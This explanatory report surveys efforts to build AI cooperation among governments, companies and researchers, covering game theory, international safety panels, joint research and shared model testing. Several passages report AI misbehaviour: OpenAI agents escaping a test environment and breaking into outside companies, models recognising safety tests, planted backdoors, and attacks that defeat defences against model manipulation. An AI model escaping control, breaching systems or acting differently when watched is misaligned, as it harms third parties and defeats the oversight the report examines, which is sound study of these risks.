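# Projects to build cooperation on AI among governments, companies and researchers, and what they have achieved

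## Who has to cooperate on AI, why it is hard, and how to judge a project

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. In 2026 those companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and several developers in China. They compete for customers, investors and staff, while their governments compete for economic and military advantage. They also share some dangers. An AI system that escapes its developer's control can hurt people who never dealt with that developer, and a bad enough accident would damage the whole industry. Cooperation on AI means trying to manage such dangers together while continuing to compete. It includes joint scientific reports, shared tests, public promises, the exchange of warnings and talks between rival states.

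Pressure to cooperate on AI rose sharply in the summer of 2026. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had left a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a statement released a week later, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 people from the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without halting them completely, so that safety work can keep up.

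### The parties and what they hold

A stakeholder is a party that influences how AI develops or is affected by the results. The public feels most of the effects but acts mainly through others, so the stakeholders that matter for cooperation projects are governments, AI companies and researchers.

Companies control what is scarcest in this work, the models and the information about them. Only a developer can let outsiders run an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, before the model goes on sale. A developer is also usually the first to learn of an AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm or acts outside its developer's control, and it can choose whether to report it. Many developers publish a safety framework, their own rules for which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them, but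 outsiders cannot easily see whether staff follow it. Companies can also trade access to their models. In August 2026 the leading companies met officials at the White House and came away with a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Smaller developers objected to the secrecy around it.

People disagree about what the companies want. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants time for safety work, on terms that let developers keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead. In June 2026, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is less trusting, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and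 preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for restraint. A project needs terms that would still work if the less flattering account of the companies' motives were true, but it does not have to decide which account is right.

Governments can pass laws, spend public money and negotiate with other states. They can turn a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise by a company or state that no law enforces, into a legal duty backed by fines. They can also remove legal obstacles to cooperation. Rivals that agree on safety measures risk an investigation under competition law, and Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this risk may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Several governments run AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks, though some have renamed theirs.

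Even within one country, governments want different things. President Trump treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy and has vowed not to stifle the technology, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The state legislators who sponsored three American AI safety laws put protecting the public first in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Countries also fear falling behind one another. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this fear as a formula in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By that measure, a country that pauses alone loses security every month, however much safer its models become. The think tank IFP has therefore proposed that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare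 verification, meaning any method one party can use to check that another keeps its promise.

Researchers bring expertise, and a credibility that companies and ministries often lack. Those inside the companies can also withhold their labour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them, and says those companies then took more interest in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but researchers do have leverage where a few hundred people are hard to replace. Researchers outside the companies can serve as embedded evaluators, with continuing access to a company's staff and systems that is close to an employee's. They can also take part in unofficial talks, known as track-two dialogue, between experts from rival countries who do not speak for their governments.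 But outside researchers depend on companies for access and on others for funding, and without both they have little to assess.

The researchers' motives vary too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement. According to The Decoder, he saw its main value in shared awareness that coordination is necessary, and he would rather have the companies design the mechanisms for it before the government steps in.

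### Why parties that want caution may still rush

The signed statement "Pacing the Frontier" says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can describe this pressure precisely. In a simple example, two companies each decide whether to develop AI carefully or to rush. The numbers below are illustrative and show what one company gains in each case.

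| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3 | 3 |
| It rushes, the rival is careful | 4 | 2 |
| It is careful, the rival rushes | 0 | 0 |
| Both rush | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company always does better by rushing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival rushes. So both companies rush, and each gets 1 when it could have had 3 if both had been careful. Trust does not help, because a company that is certain its rival will be careful can get the highest payoff, 4, by rushing. Any penalty on rushing greater than 1 makes caution the better choice, because rushing gains a company exactly 1 whatever its rival does.

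The Stag Hunt changes only one number. A side that rushes against a careful rival now gets 2, perhaps because customers punish a careless product or because the lead does not last. If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, caution yields 3*p* on average and rushing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so caution is better when *p* is greater than one half. Information and verification can therefore be enough without any penalty for rushing, because anything that convinces each side that the other is probably careful makes caution the better choice for both. But a rumour that the rival has started to rush can also be enough to lower *p* below one half and start a race that neither side wanted.

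*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that a company should cooperate when it expects to gain more from cooperating than from defecting, given how likely it thinks the other company is to cooperate. The paper derives five ways to encourage cooperation: more trust, a larger gain from joint caution, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a larger loss when everybody rushes. A funder can ask which of these a project would change, and by how much. Suppose that in the Stag Hunt above a government guarantees careful developers some public contracts, so that being careful alone has a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0. A developer then has reason to be careful if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to be careful, down from one-half.

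Real companies interact repeatedly, which makes the prisoner's dilemma less severe. Each can be careful for as long as the other is, and rush in every later round once the other has rushed. A company that cheats then gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round, so cheating is the worse choice for any company that values the next round at more than a third of the present one. This assumes that cheating is detected after one round. Slower verification weakens an agreement even if it eventually catches every cheat. If detection takes four rounds, a company has to value each round at about three quarters of the one before for cheating to be the worse choice.

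The central question is which game the AI industry is playing, and the literature has no single answer. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reviews the work of the political scientist Robert Jervis, who analysed arms races as both games. In the Stag Hunt version, a state prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from others. A project to share test methods may therefore succeed with good information alone, while an agreement among the same companies on how fast to develop AI fails without a penalty for breaking it.

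The answer also depends on how large the danger is. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop safely earn 59 points each. Two who never do can expect 68 points each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a final loss. Developing safely together is therefore better only if the risk of that loss exceeds about 13 percent. Below that, the players have no reason to agree on safety. Two companies that disagree about the risk can therefore disagree about whether there is anything to cooperate on, which is one reason to fund a shared account of the facts. The experiment's main finding was that players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often, which is a warning for anyone who wants to bring in weaker competitors.

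Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, put speed and risk into one model. Two firms each choose a development speed from zero (a pause) to one (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed slower speed *g*. As long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached, nothing can go wrong. Above it, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end the profits of both. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. The outcome turns on the effective hazard, a single number for how much the risk of disaster takes off the value of racing:

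- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting joint restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case between them, at 0.9. Both firms would be better off pacing together, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it races at once. That small difference is enough to make the leader race if it expects its rival to. This is the Stag Hunt again, in which each firm's best choice depends on what it expects of the other. If firms keep internal models hidden for a time before release, pacing at intermediate risk can be sustained only if that delay is short enough. At low risk the firms earn more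 by racing, and because the model includes only their own lost profits, the harm to everyone else gives them no reason to stop. Only somebody responsible for the public, in practice a government, has a motive to change that result.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. In Gan's model, three racing companies cross the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months. A common rule would extend that to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption from a published scenario, so the size of the drop is not a forecast. A more useful result is that if one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way and most of the benefit disappears. Gan assumes that each company sets its research effort once, whereas Fudenberg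 and Koh assume that companies watch each other and respond. Much of the disagreement about whether companies can restrain themselves comes from this difference in assumptions, and verification would make the more hopeful assumption true.

There is some historical evidence that penalties help. Askell and colleagues compare two US schemes of industry self-regulation, Responsible Care in the chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator backs it and can impose sanctions.

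### Four levels of evidence

Organisers of cooperation projects tend to report what is easy to count. A four-level scale separates the different kinds of result. The first level is activity, which means meetings and documents. The second is a commitment, which is a specific promise. The third is changed behaviour, which means that a party starts or stops doing something. The fourth is reduced harm, which means that fewer people get hurt or a disaster becomes less likely.

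The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows how much activity, commitments and changed behaviour can differ. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the one-page text at a table with the president. The ceremony counts as activity. The promise of "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, counts as a commitment, though Gan points out that it carries no penalties. An auditor working at a company that had none before would be an example of changed behaviour. Gan argues that the accord would not slow the race even if every signatory kept its word, because it puts no limit on research. Its audits could still make development safer.

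Reduced harm is the level that matters most and the hardest to observe. Suppose a project halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would then be about 90 percent with the project and 82 percent without it, so such a decade would be almost no evidence that the project worked. Counts of smaller incidents give more data but can mislead, because a good reporting scheme raises the number of known incidents. For most projects, changed behaviour is the highest level a funder can hope to confirm within a few years, and the funder needs separate technical evidence that the new behaviour reduces harm.

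At every level, a project's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Imagine that ten companies sign a pledge to let outsiders test their models. Five already do so when they sign, and eight do a year later. Among five companies that do not sign, the number rises from one to two over the same period. The share rises by 30 percentage points among the signatories and by 20 among the others, so the pledge accounts for perhaps 10 points, or one company. Even that is probably too high if the companies that signed were already more inclined to allow outside tests.

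### Three ways to fool oneself

The most common mistake is to count meetings as results. On the day of the accord, the president's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, while Amodei, who had just signed it, called it only "a start", as Basu reported. Neither remark is evidence of what the companies did next. Before a meeting, an evaluator should write down which observable act would count as success, and by what date.

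Another mistake is to credit a project with what companies would have done anyway. Anthropic promised in Amodei's September essay to admit embedded evaluators, more than two weeks before the accord. Evaluators have since started work there, which is a change in behaviour, but the accord did not cause the promise. A company that refused such access before September 29 and granted it afterwards would be better evidence that the accord had an effect. Amodei makes a larger counterfactual claim in the November essay, that the existence of a company run like Anthropic can lower the total risk from AI. He concedes in the same essay that a company at the front also speeds up the field, which raises risk, and nobody has measured the net effect.

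The last trap is to hear only from those who signed. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" include chief scientists of rival companies, but only a small share of staff signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints a count by Andrew Trask that compares signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8 percent of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI unit DeepMind, or about 4 percent across the three. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, and those who didn't sign may not oppose the letter. Many may never have seen it or may have feared for their jobs. A project that interviews only signatories will not learn what holds the others back, which matters because a company that stays out may set the pace for the rest.

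The tasks of cooperation call for different mixtures of information, verification and penalties. The table gives one current project or proposal for each.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Agree on the facts | International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by experts from many countries |
| Test models together | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links AI safety institutes |
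| Share warnings | Frontier Model Forum, a joint body of AI companies |
| Win promises and check them | White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| Let outsiders work inside companies | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic |
| Set the pace of development | "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' statement |
| Stay within competition law | Felstead's proposals for US antitrust policy |
| Open talks between rival states | US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents |
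| Build coalitions of the willing | Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a circle of governments that Japan convened |
| Bring in every country | United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

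## Producing a shared scientific account and joint research

Disagreement about how dangerous AI is can keep rivals from cooperating on it. Expert panels try to narrow that disagreement by reviewing the research and publishing conclusions that rival governments can all quote. Two such panels work on AI. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which a group of countries commissioned in 2023 and which focuses on the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. The other, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, first met in March 2026 and also covers benefits and social effects. Several other projects fund joint research on problems that both panels describe as unsolved.

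### From mandate to published text

A shared scientific report starts with a mandate that establishes who commissioned it and what it may cover. The nations at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the series whose second edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The UN General Assembly created the UN panel through resolution 79/325, adopted on August 26, 2025. Neither the report series nor the panel recommends policies. The resolution also limits the panel to non-military matters, so its reports leave out autonomous weapons. That limit presumably made agreement easier, but it excludes the area where states distrust one another most.

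The two bodies choose their authors differently. For the International AI Safety Report, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed to the text under its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UN panel has 40 members, who write the reports themselves. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Secretary-General proposed the final 40, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole. The resolution requires a balance of regions and of men and women. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government.

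The UN panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, described the drafting to the General Assembly in June 2026 (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members ranked seven topics, from the science of AI to its economic effects, and joined the working group that best fitted their expertise. Everyone could read every group's drafts and sit in on its meetings. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule but had no extra say, and a small editorial group made urgent decisions. Most members had two or three meetings a week. Bengio gave much of the credit to a three-day retreat in Madrid in April and asked governments to fund more of them. His account suggests that panels working mostly online should budget for at least one such meeting early on.

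The designs differ most in how they handle comments from governments. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the best-known body of this kind, governments help set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, as Oweke explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments comment on the International AI Safety Report through advisers they nominate. Companies comment too, and the reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers have full discretion over the content and can reject any of these comments. The UN's AI panel has the same discretion, and no government approves its reports.

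The *Preliminary Report* by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it, so one objector cannot block the text. This rule helped the 40 members finish on time, but readers cannot tell which findings the members disagreed about. The IPCC partly addresses this problem by attaching standard terms to its main findings, so that "likely", for instance, means a probability of at least 66 percent. A panel on AI could do the same with little extra work.

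Organisers time the reports for meetings where governments will discuss them. The second International AI Safety Report came out on February 3, 2026, two weeks before an AI summit in India. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* followed on July 1, days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Between full reports, both groups publish shorter texts on particular subjects.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
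|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in choosing people | Nominate authors | Nominate one adviser each | Vote on the list of members |
| Governments' power over the text | Review drafts, approve the summary | Comment through advisers | None |
| Time between full reports | Six to seven years | About one year | One year |
| Faster texts | Special reports | Key Updates | Thematic briefs |

### What the International AI Safety Report has found

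The first full *International AI Safety Report*, commissioned by 30 nations and prepared by 96 experts, appeared on January 29, 2025. It sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" effects on society, such as job losses. On the most disputed subject, the loss of human control over AI, it recorded that some experts find it implausible, others think it likely, and others consider it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The report also described an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who wait for strong evidence may act too late, while those who act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless.

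Two Key Updates followed in the autumn of 2025, one in October on new capabilities and their implications for risk, and one in November on safeguards. The November update reported that skilled attackers could get past a model's protections about half the time if they had ten attempts. It also reported that an attacker could plant a hidden behaviour in a model, to trigger later, with as few as 250 malicious documents in its training data. At least 12 companies now had a safety framework, more than twice as many as before.

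The 2026 edition reported gold-medal performance in mathematics and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, highlights three of its risk findings: 23 percent of the highest-performing AI tools for biology had potential for misuse, an AI agent had reached the top 5 percent in a cybersecurity competition, and models had learned to tell a safety test from real use. The last finding matters for cooperation because several of the arrangements that governments and companies have since built depend on such tests, and a model that recognises a test can behave well during it and badly in real use.

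The report also lost its most important sponsor, the United States, which backed the first edition but not the second, as Bengio confirmed to Time magazine in February 2026. The United States is home to most of the leading developers, and American companies helped to review the text.

### The UN panel, its first texts and its opponents

The members of the UN panel began their terms nine days after the second edition came out. The General Assembly had appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the member Russia had nominated, citing links with Russian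 state institutions, including a state-owned bank.

The *Preliminary Report* covers more topics than its counterpart but treats each danger in less depth. It cites estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. It warns that no reliable method exists for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also includes problems that a panel of safety specialists from rich countries might well have missed, such as machine translation errors in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that have turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". For a health ministry in the region, such errors may be a more pressing AI safety problem than an AI agent escaping human control, and their inclusion gives the ministry a reason to read the rest of the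 report.

The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to company promises, and found that they rarely include any measurement of whether they work. It says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about their effectiveness, and has named the subject as a possible topic for a later brief.

The panel's first thematic brief, on September 21, examined the incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the brief, names three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal that its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel found all three in the incident.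 It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety. The panel's first full annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### Independence or buy-in, speed or consensus

Anyone who sets up such a body has to decide how much influence to give governments. The main argument for the IPCC's method is that officials find it harder to disown a text they have reviewed and approved. But the method also brings delay and political bargaining over sentences. Oweke, who negotiated at the UN on behalf of 134 developing countries, says they wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence, and largely got their way. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping the technology companies at a distance, but four of the panel's 40 members have their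 main job at a large American technology company.

The resolution does not say how the panel should make its rules, because governments could not agree on them. Oweke thinks this gives the members valuable freedom but leaves them to invent their own procedures while also writing reports. Britain asked the new members to publish how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion. The EU asked in June how the panel manages conflicts of interest in practice. The panel needs good answers to both because it has no government approval to point to, and its procedures are the main thing a sceptical minister can check.

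The American refusal seems to have come from opposition to the UN's involvement in AI rather than from the panel's design. The United States raised that objection in the General Assembly, and no procedure for approving drafts would have resolved it. The International AI Safety Report gave Washington a way to comment and an adviser's seat, yet it lost American support at almost the same time. At least for the United States, the government that matters most here, support seems to depend more on what the government already wants than on how much control it gets over the text.

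Requiring consensus can also weaken a report's warnings. When 40 scientists must agree, Ressa told the General Assembly, "you build toward the center", and the result is "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A government that takes the agreed text as a best estimate will therefore tend to underestimate the dangers that members could not agree on. Ressa also said that members agreed across national lines on most issues with surprising ease, and that differences between nations were not the hardest part. This is encouraging for anyone planning a panel with both Chinese and American scientists.

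Groups can also agree on wording because it leaves out something awkward. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes this criticism of the panel's definition of AI, which describes machines that perceive, learn and act but doesn't mention the people who build them. Salvaggio sees a steady drift away from developers when comparing it with earlier definitions from the OECD and the EU. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the *Preliminary Report* does state elsewhere that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm. But lawmakers tend to copy definitions, so the omission could carry over into law.

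The most common criticism of consensus reports is that the technology overtakes them, and the record supports it. The 2025 edition was finished in early December 2024, before OpenAI announced the test results of its o3 model, and Bengio had to add a note about them. The UN panel published its *Preliminary Report* three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the summer's break-ins. That report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, systems can handle tasks three to eight times as long by the time the next annual report appears.

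Defenders of the panels reply that the useful findings are the ones that change slowly. The evidence dilemma and the lack of reliable methods of control were as real in late 2026 as in early 2025. Defenders also argue that short updates remove much of the delay. The UN panel's brief came out two months after OpenAI's disclosure, and over two months the same growth rate multiplies task length by only 1.2 to 1.4. By comparison, the UN's biodiversity panel takes about three years to produce an assessment.

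The faster texts get less scrutiny, however, and the panel issued its brief as an "advance unedited version". Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to nearly everything about it. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, that the company's security and oversight failed, and that companies should be made legally liable. They also fault the panel for reading human motives into the agents' written notes. Some of this is unfair, since the panel called neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson of the incident, and the brief discusses liability. It is also possible both that an agent picked up a dangerous goal and that its developer was careless. The emphasis still matters, because a government will fund research if it sees a scientific puzzle but change its liability law if it sees negligence.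 A longer review with outside experts might have given more room to the negligence reading.

### Who has used the reports

The clearest link between a report and a law is in California. In June 2025, a working group convened by the state's governor published recommendations on frontier AI that drew on the International AI Safety Report, including its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. The legislature then cited the working group in SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. This is better evidence of influence than most panels can offer, but California's legislature had already passed a tougher AI safety bill in August 2024, five months before the International AI Safety Report's first edition, and only the governor's veto stopped it. The report probably strengthened the arguments for the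 later law and gave it some scientific authority, but the state would most likely have passed some law of this kind anyway.

The UN panel also used its predecessor's work in its *Preliminary Report*, which adopts the idea of the evidence dilemma and cites the 2026 edition for it. But Bengio leads one body and co-chairs the other, so this is weak evidence that the idea persuaded anyone new.

Two days after the September brief came out, Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. He said that the companies building the most powerful systems "offer no convincing technical solutions" to risks that they themselves call catastrophic (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). The speech counts only as activity rather than a result, though few scientific panels reach the Security Council within seven months. It also carries a risk, because a co-chair who presses governments to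 act makes it easier for opponents to dismiss the panel's reports as advocacy, even when the reports recommend nothing.

### Research that rivals do together

In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of American AI companies and scientists from leading Chinese institutions, met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety research to do next. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of the meeting, explicitly builds on the International AI Safety Report. It divides the work into assessing risks, developing systems that people can trust, and keeping control of systems after release. Its main argument is that sharing some AI safety research is in competitors' own interest, just as rival aircraft makers share safety information because a crash hurts them all. The document is not binding and came with no funding, so a funder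 should judge it by whether later grants follow its priorities.

In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. OpenAI added £5.6 million in February 2026 and Microsoft also joined, bringing the total to £27 million. By then the project had selected about 60 research projects in eight countries, for an average of at most £450,000 each. Rival companies now pay into a government-run fund, which is a change in behaviour, although the sums are modest relative to their budgets. Most of the research is too recent to judge.

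The AI Safety Fund divides control differently. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started it with several philanthropic donors in October 2023, and it has allocated more than $10 million. Its calls for proposals have covered biological risks, cyber risks and the evaluation of AI agents. The independent Meridian Institute ran the fund until the institute closed in 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' joint body, took over. Grant-holders who study the companies' models therefore depend on an organisation that the companies control. That need not distort their findings, but the fund would be more credible if outsiders chose the projects and the researchers could publish without permission.

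The Cooperative AI Foundation pays for research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people, not on cooperation between companies. It started in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from a donor. Its best-known product is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, which describes three ways in which groups of AI agents can go wrong. They can fail to coordinate even when they share a goal, fight over different goals, or collude against the people they are supposed to serve. The foundation also helped to run a contest in 2024 for agents that had to deal with unfamiliar partners. The agents still cooperated unreliably, especially where they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* cites Hammond and colleagues in support of its finding that tests of a single agent cannot reveal dangers that arise among many.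 Research the foundation funded thus reached governments, through the panel, in about 17 months.

Staff of rival laboratories also write papers together without any special fund. In July 2025 more than 40 researchers, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned that some training methods could destroy this advantage, and asked developers to measure how readable the reasoning remains and to consider the result when they train and release models. OpenAI published a set of tests for this in December 2025. The joint paper may not have prompted them, because OpenAI's researchers had already warned in March 2025 against training that teaches models to hide their intentions.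 But the paper turned one company's view into a common position among experts at several companies, which may make each company less likely to abandon it quietly.

In October 2025 another group, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, produced a more concrete result. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, they attacked 12 published defences against attempts to manipulate language models, adapting their methods to each. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had reported success rates near zero. A joint team is useful for this work because a company may stop too early when attacking only its own defences, and invites suspicion about its motives when attacking a rival's. The paper also cost far less than an international panel, and any developer could act on it immediately.

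Research across borders was common long before these projects began. The AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University, found that papers by American and Chinese co-authors increased fivefold between 2010 and 2021, and that no other pair of countries produced more joint AI papers. Those figures cover all AI research, of which safety is a small part, and they end before the worst of the recent tension. Because such collaboration is common, a grant to an international team may pay for a partnership that already existed. A fund could test whether its grants lead to new partnerships by comparing its grant-holders' later co-authors with those of applicants it narrowly turned down.

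Joint safety research is also difficult between rival states because it can expose sensitive information or help a competitor build stronger systems. Bucknall and colleagues examined this problem in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) and judged that research on verification and shared protocols may suit such cooperation. Rivals would need both before they could safely rely on each other's promises.

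## Testing AI models together

Two skilled teams can run the same test on the same AI model and report different scores. This makes cooperation harder, because a promise to hold back dangerous models means little if the parties cannot agree which models are dangerous. Ten governments have worked on this problem since November 2024 through a network of their AI safety institutes. Rival companies have also tested each other's models, and two plans for testing the most advanced models before they go on sale appeared in 2026.

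### Why scores differ

The first exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes showed that small differences in testing can change a model's score. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's first score was 89.9 percent, against 94.8 for the UK and 96.4 for the United States, according to the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

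The teams then exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how each program picked the final answer out of the text, and to limits on how long the model could reason. After they corrected for this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

Differences in effort are harder to remove. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, the British team gave the model basic instructions and got a score of 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time improving its instructions and got 82.7. All three results are valid, but the British one is closer to what a casual user would see, and the American one to what a determined user could get out of the model.

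Testers call drawing out a model's abilities "elicitation", and it matters most when the ability is dangerous. If a rule required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80, this model would have needed them by the American test but not by the British one. The institutes dealt with this by reporting a range of scores for different levels of effort. They also discussed registering methods before a test, so that nobody can choose the most convenient one afterwards.

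### Ten members and a new name

The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. They launched it in San Francisco in 2024, building on a statement from the AI summit in Seoul earlier that year. Their founding text promised a new phase of cooperation on AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the title and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator.

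Members describe the purpose of the renamed network differently. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, presented its work as a way to build trust in AI, as quoted in UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements*. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

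The United States stayed out of the network's second and third exercises, but it hosted the other members in San Diego in the month the network changed its name. The network may have had to adopt a narrower, technical purpose to keep the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, even though the new name can easily look like a retreat from safety. If so, the change was probably worthwhile, since the exercises had been about methods of measurement from the start.

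### From chatbots to agents

| Exercise | Who ran it | Models | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | All members except the United States | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | About 700 prompts in English, translated in whole or part into nine languages |
| July 2025 | All members except the United States | Unnamed models, some open and some closed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages, plus hacking challenges |

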